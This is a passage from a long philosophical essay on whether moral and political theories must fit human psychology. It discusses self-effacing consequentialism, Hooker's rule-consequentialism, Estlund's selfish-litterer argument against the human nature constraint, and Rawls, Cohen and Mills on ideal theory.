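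Parfit is more cautious. He says that if people construct morality together, it is plausible that its principles must be public, but if moral theories can be true in a more straightforward way, they could be true without being suitable to make public. He also doubts that consequentialism would be wholly self-effacing. If everyone forgot why they had adopted their new morality, nobody would revise it when circumstances changed, even if it began to make nuclear war more likely, so at least a few people should remember. He adds that these people need not have any special status, and would reveal what they knew only if the common morality became disastrous.

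The objection still stands, because those few would be deceiving everyone else about something important. But most reasons for following simple rules do not require secrecy. Colin could read the calculation about promises, accept it, and keep his promises because of it. Secrecy would be useful only if understanding the reasons for a rule made people much worse at following it. David McNaughton has argued that people cannot keep Hare's two kinds of thinking apart as his theory requires. Hare replied that he did it himself, which shows that it is possible but not that it is easy for everyone.

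### Hooker's costs of teaching

Brad Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, makes human limits part of the criterion of rightness itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), full rule-consequentialism selects rules only by how good their results are and then judges acts by those rules. The entry traces the idea to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that moral rules should aim at the good of mankind but that people should then follow them.

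Driver (2002), in a review of Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World*, quotes his rule-consequentialist view that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks the code that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Value here means well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and the calculation includes all the burdens of getting people to internalise the code. Children start out mostly selfish, so teaching a more demanding code takes more time and effort and causes more distress, and the teaching has to be repeated in every generation.

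Suppose a rule of giving a tenth would produce 100 units of well-being in each generation, but teaching it would reduce well-being by 20. A rule of giving half would produce 200, but teaching it would reduce well-being by 150. The first has a net value of 80 and the second 50, so Wanda and Colin each owe a tenth. If all children were as warm as Wanda, teaching the second rule might reduce well-being by only 60. Its net value would then be 140, and everyone would owe half. On Hooker's view, then, the temperaments found in the population affect what everyone owes, but Colin's own coldness does not reduce what he owes.

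In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker also argues that act-consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure made up mostly of rules, but that doing so can be problematic if rules play no part in their criterion of rightness. Someone who follows their advice and keeps all 100 promises acts wrongly five times by the act-consequentialist standard. If the rule in the best code is simply to keep promises, Hooker can say that she acts rightly every time.

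Railton objects that the best code might be disastrous when other people do not follow it. Hooker replies that the code would include a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules to do so. This deals with the worst cases, but in many others keeping a rule still does slightly more harm than good. If results are all that matter, it is hard to see why anyone should keep the rule in those cases. Hooker answers that he defends rule-consequentialism mainly because it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do, not because people must always aim at the best results. This makes his theory consistent, but a utilitarian who trusts the archangel more than our convictions has no reason to adopt it.

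### Whether a theory owes people guidance

Väyrynen argues that the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not explain why a theory must give usable guidance. The principle frees the bystander who does not know the safe's combination from a duty to stop the bomb only if "can" includes being able to know what to do. Philosophers would then have to decide whether that means what this person, a normal person or the best human mind could know. That is a moral question, and the meaning of "ought" does not settle it.

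Väyrynen appeals instead to autonomy and fairness. Someone who accepts a theory but cannot reliably find out what it requires has to fall back on tradition, self-interest or tossing a coin, so they cannot govern themselves by their own ideals. It is also unfair if conscientious people of normal ability can live morally successful lives only by luck. Väyrynen compares this to a class in which everyone must pass a swimming test. Some will find the test easier than others, but it is fair only if all of them can do well enough to pass.

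Two-level theories can meet much of this demand. Väyrynen allows that different people may need different strategies. On his view, someone who follows simple rules is guided by the theory behind them if her use of the rules is sensitive to how well they work. Hare's archangel and a thoughtful rule-keeper could therefore both be following utilitarianism. It is less clear that the prole is following it, since he follows his rules only because someone taught them to him. A wholly self-effacing theory would guide nobody in this sense, because nobody would accept it.

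Blameless wrongdoing is harder to reconcile with the demand for fairness. According to Väyrynen, a life full of wrong acts is not much of a moral success, even if the person deserves little blame for them. Railton says that when an act-consequentialist calls an act "not right", this means only that the agent could have done something better, not that the act had no merit. That makes the verdict on Juan less harsh but also less useful, since hardly anyone ever does the best act available. Hooker's code offers more usable guidance because it sets requirements that most people can learn to meet, though usable guidance is only one merit among others.

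In *Making Morality Work* (2018), Holly Smith examines a stricter requirement, the Usability Demand, which holds that a moral theory is acceptable only if every agent can use it to make a decision on each occasion. She considers three responses. The pragmatic response is to change the criterion of rightness until people can use it. The austere response is to reject the demand and attribute any failure to the agent. The hybrid response is to keep the criterion and add other guides for people who cannot apply it directly.

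Holly Smith distinguishes error, which leads people to the wrong answer, from uncertainty, which can leave them with no answer. A review of *Making Morality Work* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that she prefers the austere response to error. For uncertainty, she develops a hybrid with a ranked list of guides. A high-ranked guide might be to maximise expected value, and a simpler one might be to do what your predecessor in office did. In simple cases, the subjectively right act is the one recommended by the highest-ranked guide that the agent can use. Colin could then have a definite answer about what to give without knowing what every charity will do with his money. But easy-to-use guides can still lead people badly wrong, so someone has to check that they work.

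In *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, Clarke-Doane (2021) replies that no moral theory is usable by everyone in the sense most relevant to action. Someone who knew all the moral facts could still ask what to do. Colin might know that he ought to give £4,000 and still wonder whether to give it. If Clarke-Doane is right, this limit applies to every moral theory, including those that critics of utilitarianism prefer.

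### A stronger objection from self-effacement

Richard Chappell rejects the usual objection that a self-effacing theory must be false, but has suggested a stronger one. It goes roughly like this:

1. A rational agent can function well in a wide range of normal circumstances.
2. A morally ideal agent can be rational.
3. An agent who perfectly fits utilitarianism could not function well in normal circumstances.
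4. If the agent who perfectly fits a theory is not morally ideal, the theory is false.
5. So utilitarianism is false.

This avoids Parfit's reply about Satan, because a world in which Satan punishes people for believing the truth is not normal, and here the problem would come from the utilitarian's own way of thinking in ordinary life. The argument also allows that constant calculation might be rational for a god but not for a human being, so an archangel's success with it is no defence of it for humans.

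Utilitarians can resist the argument at two points. Railton and Parfit separate the truth of a criterion from the question of which dispositions people should have, so they have reason to reject premise 4. Chappell treats that premise as true by definition, which seems too quick, since the two sides disagree partly about whether a theory of right action must also describe an ideal mind. Premise 3 is weaker still. As Chappell points out, it is most plausible if a utilitarian agent must decide everything by explicit calculation. But someone who wanted the best results and knew that she misjudged one ordinary promise in ten would keep her promises because she was a good utilitarian.

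## Whether people are required to do what they cannot bring themselves to do

Hare and Hooker would give Colin a rule much easier to follow than the principle of utility. He could reply that he cannot bring himself to follow even "give a tenth". Every time he sets up a standing order, he cancels it. If "ought" implies "can", and Colin really cannot give, then he has no duty to give. If nearly everyone were like him, a theory that demanded a tenth of everyone's income would seem false.

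In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) rejects this reasoning. He writes about what justice requires of whole societies, but he starts from cases about individuals, so much of his argument applies to Colin too. He argues against what he calls the human nature constraint, the view that a political theory is false if people will never meet its requirements because human nature leaves them unable to muster the motivation. Critics have long used this idea against socialism, and socialists have often answered that people are, or could become, less selfish than the critics think. Estlund grants the selfishness for the sake of argument, but denies that it would refute socialism.

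### The selfish litterer

Estlund accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. But people constantly fail to do things they could easily have done. Estlund (2020) points out in *Precis of Utopophobia* that he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, although it would be easy. So a confident prediction that people will not meet a standard does not show that they cannot meet it.

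Colin's case is harder because something in him seems to stop him from giving. To deal with such cases, Estlund proposes that a person has an ability just when she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. A lucky success is not enough. Anyone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but nobody has the ability to do it, because on average only one attempt in 52 succeeds.

On this account, whether Colin can donate depends on what would happen if he didn't give up. If he set up the standing order and left it alone, the charity would get the money, so he can donate and fails only because he gives up. "I can't bring myself to do it" can therefore be true even when "I can't do it" is false.

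A critic could complain that Estlund has simply defined the problem away, so he also relies on an example. Bill dumps his household rubbish by the road because that is less trouble than disposing of it properly. He has no phobia, compulsion or illness. He is just deeply selfish, and although he wishes he had more willpower, he cannot bring himself to stop. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that this frees him from the duty not to dump. The argument then goes like this:

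1. Bill cannot bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish, but he still has a duty to stop.
2. If an incapacity of this kind does not cancel one person's duty, it does not cancel anyone's duty when everybody shares it.
3. So people can have a duty that human nature prevents them from bringing themselves to fulfil.
4. So the human nature constraint is false.

To support step 2, Estlund imagines a queue of people who want a moral opinion on their behaviour. Nina stands behind Bill and makes the same plea, and Kim stands behind Nina. Each gets the same answer as Bill, and nobody's case would improve even if the queue contained the whole human race. If this is right, Griffin was wrong to think that morality can require only what normal people can bring themselves to do.

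### Traits that people share and traits that they cannot change

Southwood (2015), in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, grants that Bill has his duty but denies step 2. In his view, a trait belongs to human nature only if a person could have done little or nothing to change it. Most people cannot bring themselves to turn up naked at the office because of social norms, but a person could get over this by spending enough time with naturists. So a trait can be typical of people without being part of their nature.

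Southwood then changes the story so that Bill could have taken anti-dumping classes and read about the damage that rubbish does, but neither this nor anything else would have made him any better at resisting. Southwood thinks it is far from obvious that Bill acts wrongly when he dumps in this version.

This is a fair point about Bill, but it supports the human nature constraint less than it seems to. Bill has a better case in the new story because he could not have changed, and that would help him just as much if everyone else could change easily, so the queue behind him still makes no difference.

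Southwood thinks the constraint, even if true, hardly ever applies. A theory might require people to spend a quarter of their leisure time helping the disadvantaged. Most people may be unable to bring themselves to do this now, but selfish people can change, as Scrooge did. Parents may be unable to stop loving their own children more than other people's, but it doesn't follow that they could never have learned to treat both groups impartially. Southwood therefore thinks Estlund should join the socialists in doubting that human nature is so limited.

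For Colin, the question then becomes whether he could have changed earlier. Temperament appears early and is fairly stable, so he may never have had much chance of becoming as warm as Wanda. But to give a tenth, he only needed to become someone who doesn't cancel a standing order, which is a much smaller change.

### An economy that people would not keep going

Estlund's main political example comes from Joseph Carens, a political theorist who designed an economy to combine equality, efficiency and freedom. In this economy, people earn different amounts in an ordinary market, and the state then redistributes the money so that everyone has the same income. Everyone has a duty to earn as much as possible before tax, even though they know they will keep only an equal share. Estlund calls the theory that justice requires both the redistribution and the duty "Pretax Max".

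People might not comply, because they would lose very little by working less. In a society of a million people, a surgeon who cut her hours and earned £50,000 less before tax would lose only 5p, because everyone would share the loss. If most people preferred more free time on those terms, there would soon be much less income to share. Carens thought the right upbringing might give people the motivation they needed. Estlund supposes that no upbringing could do this, and argues that Pretax Max might be true anyway.

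He does not mean any government should try it. He says a proposal for new institutions is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. But Pretax Max requires a society both to set up the scheme and to comply with it. A society can be required to do both even if setting up the scheme without compliance would be a disaster. Similarly, a professor may have a duty to accept a book review and write it, even if he ought to turn it down because he knows he will never write it.

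This protects the theory from objections based on predictions about behaviour, but it also limits the theory's practical guidance. A finance minister who knows that people will not comply can learn from Pretax Max that her society is unjust, but not what tax rate to set.

A more natural complaint about Pretax Max is that it is too demanding. Parents would have to give up reading bedtime stories unless the reading made them more productive, and a composer whose music nobody wanted to buy would have to find other work. Carens came to think that people should contribute to the common good, but not necessarily as much as they can. Estlund is willing to accept this, but he denies that the reason is what people can bring themselves to do. Perhaps the composer is permitted to keep composing because music is valuable, in which case he would be permitted to do so even if he would find it easy to stop.

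Estlund supports this with a comparison. If people were somewhat cruel by nature, they would clearly still have a duty to be less cruel. Likewise, the fact that people are partial by nature does not show that they have no duty to be less partial, and anyone who wants to defend partiality must explain what makes it acceptable. This seems to be the most persuasive part of Estlund's case, partly because it does not obviously depend on any definition of ability.

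### Excuses and clinical cases

Estlund sets aside addictions, phobias, compulsions and other "clinical" cases, and allows that some of these may cancel a duty. He also distinguishes between cancelling a duty and excusing someone who fails to fulfil it. Suppose a woman could save several lives by crossing a glass bridge high above a canyon, but she is too afraid of heights to step onto it. Her fear may reduce the blame she deserves without cancelling her duty to cross.

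Some fears do not excuse a failure to act. If she could cross to save a cat but not a person, or could cross only for people of her own race, the height would not be the whole explanation. Estlund also describes a doctor who cannot bring himself to work four more hours a week to help a dozen more patients, although he would do it for slightly more pay. Estlund thinks this is rather different from being afraid of the bridge. Colin may be more like the doctor. If he could keep up payments of the same size on a new car, he has no general difficulty parting with money. He just doesn't care much about the strangers, which seems to be a moral fault rather than an excuse.

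The exception for clinical cases is awkward, as Estlund partly admits when he calls the category vague. Fearfulness comes in degrees, and at some point a fearful temperament becomes a phobia. If a phobia can cancel a duty, we need to know why a slightly weaker fear cannot.

### People who try hard and fail

Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, accepts Estlund's account of ability for the sake of argument, but thinks its phrase "try and not give up" is unclear. He compares two people who want to write a book. Danny writes a few pages but stops after a week because he finds it hard work and can't be bothered to go on. Claudia writes well for a year, until despair and lack of confidence make her stop. She starts again with a new idea, and the same thing happens several more times. Wiens thinks that Danny may well be able to write a book but that Claudia can't.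 He concludes that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she repeatedly tried in good faith. On this account, some failures of motivation are real inabilities and so cancel duties.

Wiens applies this to politics by imagining a ruthless dictator who would fall if only 2% of the population joined a sustained protest, though nobody knows this. Maggie is typical of the 2% most committed to removing him. She repeatedly decides to tell her husband or her closest friend that she wants to organise a protest, but each time she is overcome by the thought that the other person may be an informer who will get her family killed, and she says nothing. Wiens argues that if even people like Maggie are unable to begin, their society is unable to build a democracy and therefore has no duty to build one, although he accepts that democracy would be morally better.

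Maggie might have no duty to protest simply because protesting would be too dangerous for her and her family. Wiens replies that there can be two sufficient reasons why she has no duty, and that her inability is one of them. That is possible, but the danger makes her case a poor test of whether motivational incapacity cancels a duty by itself. To test that, we need a case where someone tries hard to do something that it would be reasonable to ask of her, and fails.

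Wiens then argues that even improbability can cancel a duty. If having an ability means tending to succeed, we should look at how often a person would succeed across the different ways things could have gone. Suppose that in 75% of the possible situations in which Claudia makes repeated good-faith efforts, she finishes one book for every 25 attempts. Wiens would say that she can write a book. If she finishes 15 out of 25 in only 5% of those situations, and none in the rest, he would say that she cannot. So people have a duty to do something only if they are likely enough to find the motivation. Wiens leaves open how likely they must be, but if he is right, even a theory of an ideally just society must account for the motives real people are likely to have.

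Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, describes two people who do not give up easily. Tal leaves his legal career to write a book, works hard at it for months, and then reluctantly returns to the law because he misses it. Even if he does this several times, it is hard to believe that he is unable to write a book. Janna correctly believes that she must not invest in companies in apartheid South Africa. She can afford not to, and she holds out for a long time at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, but eventually she gives in. Wiens's account seems to imply that Janna was unable to keep holding out and therefore had no duty to do so, which Estlund finds implausible.

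Estlund accepts that strong feelings can destroy an ability. For example, someone climbing a very high ladder may climb easily at first, then reach rungs that she badly wants to avoid and will not climb without a good reason. Higher still, she may be so frightened that she cannot think straight or her muscles seize up. Estlund thinks she loses the ability to go on only at this last stage, when further effort would not work.

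Estlund also returns to cruelty. If people tried hard to resist cruel impulses and usually failed, Wiens's account would imply that they had no duty to resist. Wiens had anticipated this and mentioned that "ought implies can" might apply only to duties to do something, not to duties to refrain. Estlund replies that people can be cruel by doing nothing, for example by standing by when they could easily stop someone from being viciously ridiculed.

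Wiens (2016), in *Rejoinder to Estlund*, answers that Tal has changed his mind about what he prefers, whereas Claudia still prefers to write. He says Janna's case is less clear than Estlund suggests. Estlund judges that Janna has a duty and infers that she can fulfil it, but we could equally judge that she is unable to and infer that she has no duty. Wiens says much the same about Bill, who readers assume is simply being obnoxious. If Bill made persistent and sincere efforts to stop dumping and still failed, it might be hard to deny that he was unable to stop.

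Wiens also points out that someone can accept that people who try and fail are unable to do something, without accepting that people are able to do it whenever they would succeed if they tried. A person may also need the motivation to try. He complains that Estlund never directly argues against this view. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) similarly doubt accounts that explain ability by what would happen if a person tried. They argue that one defence of these accounts either fails to deal with people who cannot bring themselves to act or leaves the accounts open to obvious counterexamples.

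Wiens is right that Estlund has no independent argument for his account of ability. Kant's inference from duty to power has the same weakness. But Wiens's account depends on the judgement that Claudia is unable to write a book, which Estlund denies, so neither side can use "ought implies can" to settle the matter. Estlund assumes that principle only for the sake of argument, so if Janna turned out to be unable to stay out of South Africa, he could drop it and keep his judgement that she ought to stay out. Wiens has no equally easy answer to the problem of cruelty.

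Colin would struggle to use Wiens's account anyway. Claudia cannot write a book without months of perseverance, but Colin could give without it, by having his employer deduct the money from his pay or by donating a year's worth on a day when he feels unusually generous. A sincere attempt to give would include trying such things, so he cannot yet claim to have made one if he has only set up standing orders that he can cancel from his phone.

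### Limits of mind and limits of will

Berg (2022), in *Which Limitations Block Requirements?*, objects that Estlund treats limits on motivation and limits on thinking differently. Estlund holds that justice may require more than people can bring themselves to do, but he does not say that it may require more than they can understand or work out. Berg thinks this leaves Estlund with three unattractive options. He could let justice ignore both kinds of limit, but such a theory would be too unrealistic to count as a theory of justice. He could let both kinds of limit restrict what justice requires, but then he would have to give up his main claim. Or he could look for a principled difference between them, but Berg argues that there isn't one.

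Estlund's account of ability suggests a difference between Wanda and Colin. If Wanda tried to compare every way of dividing her money among a hundred charities, she would fail however long she persisted, whereas Colin would succeed in giving if he persisted. Berg replies that a limit on motivation can also make someone fail however long she persists.

Attention illustrates the difficulty. Suppose Colin sits down to listen to a grieving colleague, sincerely wants to follow, and finds after ten minutes that his mind has wandered. He did not decide to stop listening, so it is odd to say that he gave up, but he might have listened better if he had cared more. On the broad definition, temperament includes tendencies of attention as well as emotion, so it affects both what people want and what they can do when they try. This makes it hard to sort all of Colin's failures into failures of mind and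 failures of will. It matters less for his £4,000, since making a payment takes little attention.

### A test by incentives

Zofia Stemplowska thinks that Estlund counts too many actions as possible, but she doubts that Wiens's idea of a good-faith attempt can show where to draw the line. In *Feasibility* (2016), she asks how we could tell whether an attempt was made in good faith. If it only has to seem sincere to the person making it, people can deceive themselves. Someone who believes she is struggling against a pleasant temptation may not be struggling very hard. If we judge by outward signs, such as how much she has sacrificed, we can never rule out that she would have succeeded if she had really tried.

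Stemplowska proposes asking instead whether any conceivable incentive would move the person to act. The incentive need not be one that anybody could offer, so even immortality or eternal beauty would count. If some incentive would lead her to try and probably to succeed, she is unwilling rather than unable. Someone who normally cannot bring herself to approach a spider, but would do so if her child's happiness depended on it, is able to approach spiders. A person close to death from exhaustion may be unable to stay awake whatever anyone promises her. Stemplowska adds an exception for people who refuse because they think an act is wrong, since the fact that perhaps no reward would make someone commit murder does not show that she is incapable of it.

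In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) argues that one exception is not enough. Someone may be determined never to dance like a chicken in public, whatever he would gain, even though he has no moral objection to it. It would be strange to conclude that he is unable to do it. Estlund does not think exhaustion is a problem for his own account, since someone who has been awake long enough will fall asleep even if she keeps trying not to. He adds that he and Stemplowska both start from a general test and then allow exceptions, so neither can fault the other for doing so. He also suspects that her test would serve his purposes about as well as his own.

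Incentives seem likely to work in many of the cases that matter here. Bill would presumably take his rubbish away for £1,000, and a wealthy stranger could easily get Colin to leave his standing order alone. However, Stemplowska (2020) maintains in *The incentives account of feasibility* that her test rules out some requirements that Estlund would accept. She also thinks it leaves room for requirements that would make the world radically better if people met them.

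The test has another problem when the duty involves a sacrifice. If someone offers Colin £1 million to give away £4,000, his agreeing shows that he can make the payment, but not that he can make it at his own expense. Stemplowska would say that this objection confuses how difficult an act is with how much the person must give up to do it. She thinks that feasibility depends only on difficulty, and that someone who would act if they had to give up less is just unwilling to make the sacrifice. This is reasonable for frogs and spiders, where the act is the same with or without the reward. But Pretax Max requires people to work hard for money that they will not keep, and paying them to do it would remove what made it hard. Showing that people would do the same work for a reward therefore does not answer a critic who says that they cannot act so unselfishly.

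### Which ways of motivating people are legitimate

Erez (2023), in *Motivational Facts, Legitimacy, and the Justification of Political Ideals*, thinks this debate focuses too much on whether people can motivate themselves. History shows that others can get people to do almost anything by persuading, inspiring, bribing, brainwashing or coercing them, including risking their families to protect strangers and handing their own families to the secret police. Since politics largely consists of getting others to do what they would not otherwise do, Erez asks what it would take to make people comply with an ideal, and whether those means would be legitimate. If only illegitimate means would work, the ideal is not fully justified.

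On this view, motivation matters both for reaching the ideal and for sustaining it. Erez's example is the abolition of private property. Human nature does not rule this out, since some societies have had collective ownership. But persuasion and incentives might not be enough to move present societies to collective ownership, or to keep people from returning to private property. Whether the remaining methods are acceptable depends on one's theory of legitimate power, which Erez deliberately leaves open.

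Erez agrees with Estlund that a lack of motivation does not release people from their duties. Adultery may be wrong even if no state could legitimately eliminate it. This makes the proposal quite useful for thinking about Colin. A government might be entitled to tax him and spend the money on distant strangers, but not to put him through a programme to make him care about them. So there could be good grounds for a political ideal in which people like Colin pay, but not for one in which they all pay gladly. Neither conclusion affects what Colin ought to do with the money he has left.

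Estlund could answer that Erez has shown only what we may do in pursuit of justice, not what justice is. Cutting off thieves' hands would be wrong even if it ended theft, but a society full of theft would still be unjust if the only remedy were worse. Erez accepts that his argument has less force against theories that do not aim to guide action. For theories that do, it has an advantage over the argument about ability, because we can study which methods change behaviour without first agreeing on what "can" means.

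Erez also considers the objection that ending slavery in the United States took a civil war, and that abolition was surely justified anyway. Slaveholders would have seen very few ways of ending it as legitimate. So a theory of legitimacy that gave too much weight to the people who have to change would protect the injustices they are least willing to give up.

### How surveys bear on "ought implies can"

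Estlund and Wiens both assume "ought implies can" for the sake of argument. If the principle is part of what "ought" means, ordinary people's use of the word should follow it, and psychologists can test this by asking people about invented cases.

Suppose a man promises to meet a friend at the cinema at six, but dawdles at home until he can no longer get there in time. If most people said that he still ought to be there at six, they would seem to be rejecting the principle that "ought" implies "can".

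That answer would damage the principle less than it seems to. Someone who gives it may mean that the man ought to have left home earlier, when he could still have got there. Väyrynen's version, on which the duty and the ability must exist at the same time, allows for this. People may also be using "ought" to express disapproval. To check this, a researcher could add a second man, who is late only because his train broke down. Neither man can arrive by six, so if people said that only the first still ought to be there, they would probably be responding to his being at fault.

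Even if most people did reject "ought implies can", this would show that the principle is unintuitive, not that it is false. How much their rejection matters depends on why someone accepts the principle. If a philosopher claims that it is part of the ordinary meaning of "ought", ordinary usage would be good evidence against her. If she accepts it because it is unfair to demand the impossible, a survey gives her much less reason to change her mind.

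The cinema case also has little bearing on the dispute between Estlund and Wiens. The man who dawdles may have been unwilling to leave, but in the end the distance stops him, rather than his will. A story about someone with severe depression would be more relevant, but Estlund sets clinical conditions aside. Researchers could test the dispute directly by describing someone like Bill, who is healthy, selfish and unable to bring himself to stop. They could vary how hard he had tried, and ask separately whether he could stop, whether he ought to, and whether he was to blame. If people said that Bill could not stop but still ought to, their answers would count against "ought implies can" but support Estlund's view that Bill's selfishness does not cancel his duty.

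## Whether theories of justice may assume that everyone complies

Estlund argues that a theory of justice can be true even if people will never comply with it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls avoids the issue for most of the book by assuming strict compliance, so nobody in the society he describes is like Bill, the selfish litterer. Rawls calls the study of such a society ideal theory. Nonideal theory is about what to do when people act unjustly, or when extreme scarcity makes justice unattainable.

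Rawls called the problems of injustice pressing and urgent, but he thought that only ideal theory could give people a systematic grasp of them. Assuming that everyone complies also makes it easier to compare principles. If officials ignore a rule against bribery, its failure shows little about whether it is a good rule, so it makes sense to ask first what would happen if they followed it.

Rawls's claim that ideal theory must come first is more doubtful. Amartya Sen points out that people can tell that abolishing slavery makes a society more just without knowing what a perfectly just society would be like. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, asks separately whether ideal theory provides a benchmark for judging which of two societies is more just and whether it provides a target for long-term reform. The assumption of strict compliance suits the first purpose better. A country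 without crime is a reasonable standard for judging how lawful real countries are, but a government that planned on there being no crime would train too few police.

### How Rawls lets psychology in

Rawls assumes that people comply with just principles, but not that they are saints. The imaginary people who choose principles in his theory know the general facts of human psychology but not their own temperaments, including whether they dislike risk or tend towards pessimism. They must consider what Rawls calls the strains of commitment. Their choice is final, so they cannot in good faith agree to principles they might be unable to honour once they find out who they are.

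Rawls uses this point against utilitarianism. Suppose that under one set of institutions, half the population would have 30 units of well-being each and the other half 60. Under another set, the first half would have 10 and the second half 100. The average is 45 in the first case and 55 in the second, so a utilitarian prefers the second. But the worse-off half would have to accept much poorer lives so that people already better off could gain more. Wanda might manage this without resentment, but Colin probably would not, and the people choosing the principles do not know which of them they will resemble.

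Rawls's account of stability also relies on psychology. He calls a conception of justice stable if people who grow up under institutions that satisfy it usually come to support those institutions. He thinks children come to love parents who plainly love them, people come to trust associates who do their share, and they finally come to care about just institutions that benefit them and those they care about. At each stage, people respond in kind to how others treat them, which requires fairly little of anyone's temperament. Colin could acquire a sense of justice this way, since he would only have to return fair treatment, not feel sympathy for strangers.

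But people also respond in kind to unfairness. Rawls's account therefore better explains how a just society could last than how an unjust one could become just. If half the country evaded tax, the same tendency that would make Colin a reliable citizen of Rawls's society might lead him to evade tax as well.

Rawls revised his theory out of concern for stability. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he said that his earlier picture of a just society was unrealistic, because free people will go on disagreeing reasonably about religion and how to live. He looked for principles that people could support from these different points of view.

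### Cohen on facts and principles

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Rawls was wrong to let facts of this kind shape the basic principles of justice. One of his objections concerns what counts as complying. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities of income only if they benefit the worst-off. Suppose a doctor will work longer hours only for an extra £50,000 a year, and her extra work helps poor patients. The principle seems to allow the extra pay. Cohen replies that the inequality is necessary only because she refuses to do the work for less, and that someone who really accepted the principle would not refuse. Rawls applies the principle to society's main institutions, not to people's choices within them, so strict compliance demands much less of the doctor on his view than on Cohen's.

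Cohen's more general argument is that basic moral principles do not rest on facts at all. He defines his terms carefully, as *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* explains. A principle is a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. A fact is any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. The argument goes like this:

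1. Suppose that some fact supports a principle. For example, people need others to keep promises to them if they are to pursue their own projects, and this supports the principle that people should keep their promises.
2. Something must explain why the fact supports the principle, and the explanation will include a further principle, such as that people should help others to pursue their projects.
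3. If a fact supports the further principle too, we need another principle to explain why.
4. This cannot go on for ever.
5. So the series ends in a principle that no fact supports.

*Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) reports Cohen's three reasons for step 4. It is implausible that anyone could go on answering such questions indefinitely. The answers would also require infinitely many principles, and someone who held that many would not clearly grasp what they were or why she held them.

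A principle about people like Colin is a good test. Suppose a government should deduct money for the poor from wages because many people cancel their donations. In the table, each principle explains why the fact in the row above it matters.

| Principle | Fact that supports it |
|---|---|
| The state should deduct money for the poor from wages instead of relying on donations. | Many people cancel their donations. |
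| The state should raise this money in a way that reliably gets help to the poor. | Without reliable help, many poor people go hungry. |
| People should save others from hunger, through the state if necessary, when this costs them little. | Hunger makes human beings suffer. |
| People should save any being from suffering when this costs them little. | None |

After three steps back from the first principle, Colin's weakness of will no longer matters. The last principle does not even depend on the fact that human beings can suffer. It would still hold if they could not, though it would then give them no protection.

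So the argument works in this case, but it weakens psychological realism less than it seems to. The last principle applies only when helping is a small burden. If someone asks why, Griffin could answer that morality must not require what normal people cannot bring themselves to do, and treat this as a basic principle that rests on no further fact. What people can bring themselves to do would then affect what everyone owes, as he wants. Pogge distinguishes principles that refer to facts in their content from principles that apply only if certain facts hold. Griffin's principle is of the first kind, and Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept that some basic principles are too.

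Someone could also reject step 2. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, presents Cohen's thesis as a claim about people who try to ground their moral commitments on principles. People who don't try to do this might say that a child's hunger is a reason to feed her and that no general principle is needed to explain why. Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, objects that principles without factual support can be trivial. Anyone who accepts the first principle in the table can restate it as "if many people cancel their donations, the state should deduct the money from wages". The restatement holds whether or not people cancel, but it is hardly a deeper principle. Cohen can reply that the principle about suffering explains why cancelled donations matter, which the restatement does not.

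The practical objection is harder for Cohen to answer. *Facts, principles, and (real) politics* argues that theorists must choose between principles that do not depend on present views of human motivation and principles that reliably yield political judgements. A government could not decide from the last principle in the table alone whether to deduct anything from Colin's wages. Cohen accepts this, because he separates principles of justice from the rules that a society should adopt in view of the facts. Rawls could agree that his theory rests on some principle that does not itself depend on facts, perhaps that a society should run on terms its members could accept as free and equal people. He and Cohen would still disagree about whether to use the word "justice" for that principle or for the more detailed ones that Rawls derives from it with the help of facts.

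### Who the ideal agent resembles

Cohen's argument does not require an idealised agent, because a principle can hold independently of the facts without assuming that anyone has powers they lack. O'Neill objects to theories that treat an improved version of one favoured kind of person as the norm.

A theory might assume that adults depend on nobody and have nobody depending on them, and so count any job contract they freely sign as fair. If a mother with no savings accepts low pay because she has to feed her children this week, then by the theory's standard she has simply bargained badly. But her position is common, and the imagined bargainer resembles a man whose wife looks after the children. O'Neill proposes asking whether the people an arrangement constrains could refuse or renegotiate it. This question is just as abstract, since it mentions neither mothers nor money, but it shows what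 is wrong with the contract.

Charles Mills made a more political charge in "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology" (2005). The idealisations he lists in such theories include strict compliance, silence about oppression, and idealised views of society, institutions, and people's capacities and knowledge. A theory that describes a society with no history of injustice has no place for correcting past injustices, and attempts to correct them can look unjust. Tessman's *Idealizing Morality* (2010) gives the example of colour-blindness. Ignoring race would be reasonable in a society where race had never mattered. But if people follow the same rule in a society with a long history of racism, they will see members of a racial minority who organise against racism as the ones breaking the rule.

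Mills concludes that ideal theory is partly an ideology, meaning a set of ideas that reflects a group's unjust privileges and helps to preserve them. He argues that only the privileged benefit when philosophers ignore the subordination of women or centuries of white supremacy. He would keep Rawls's device of having people choose principles without knowing who they are. But they would know that they might turn out to be black in a white-supremacist United States, and they would choose principles for correcting its injustices.

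Mills's proposal seems better suited to working out what a society owes the victims of its past. His claim about who benefits from ideal theory is less secure. He would need evidence that ideal theory has made people less likely to notice or resist oppression, and some of its uses suggest the opposite. Tommie Shelby, for instance, has used Rawls's principles to argue that black Americans in poor neighbourhoods suffer serious injustice. A theory could also serve the interests of the privileged and still be true. But Mills does not have to show that Rawls's principles are false to show that they are the wrong place to start for someone who wants to end racism.

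### An agent who can always do right

Tessman thinks that critics like Mills still idealise people in one respect. These critics want theories to tell people which available action is best in an unjust world, and they tend to assume that someone who takes it has done nothing wrong. Tessman disagrees because she thinks that people can face moral dilemmas, in which they have a duty to do each of two things but cannot do both. Even if one duty is more important, the other remains a duty, so whatever they do will be wrong in some way.

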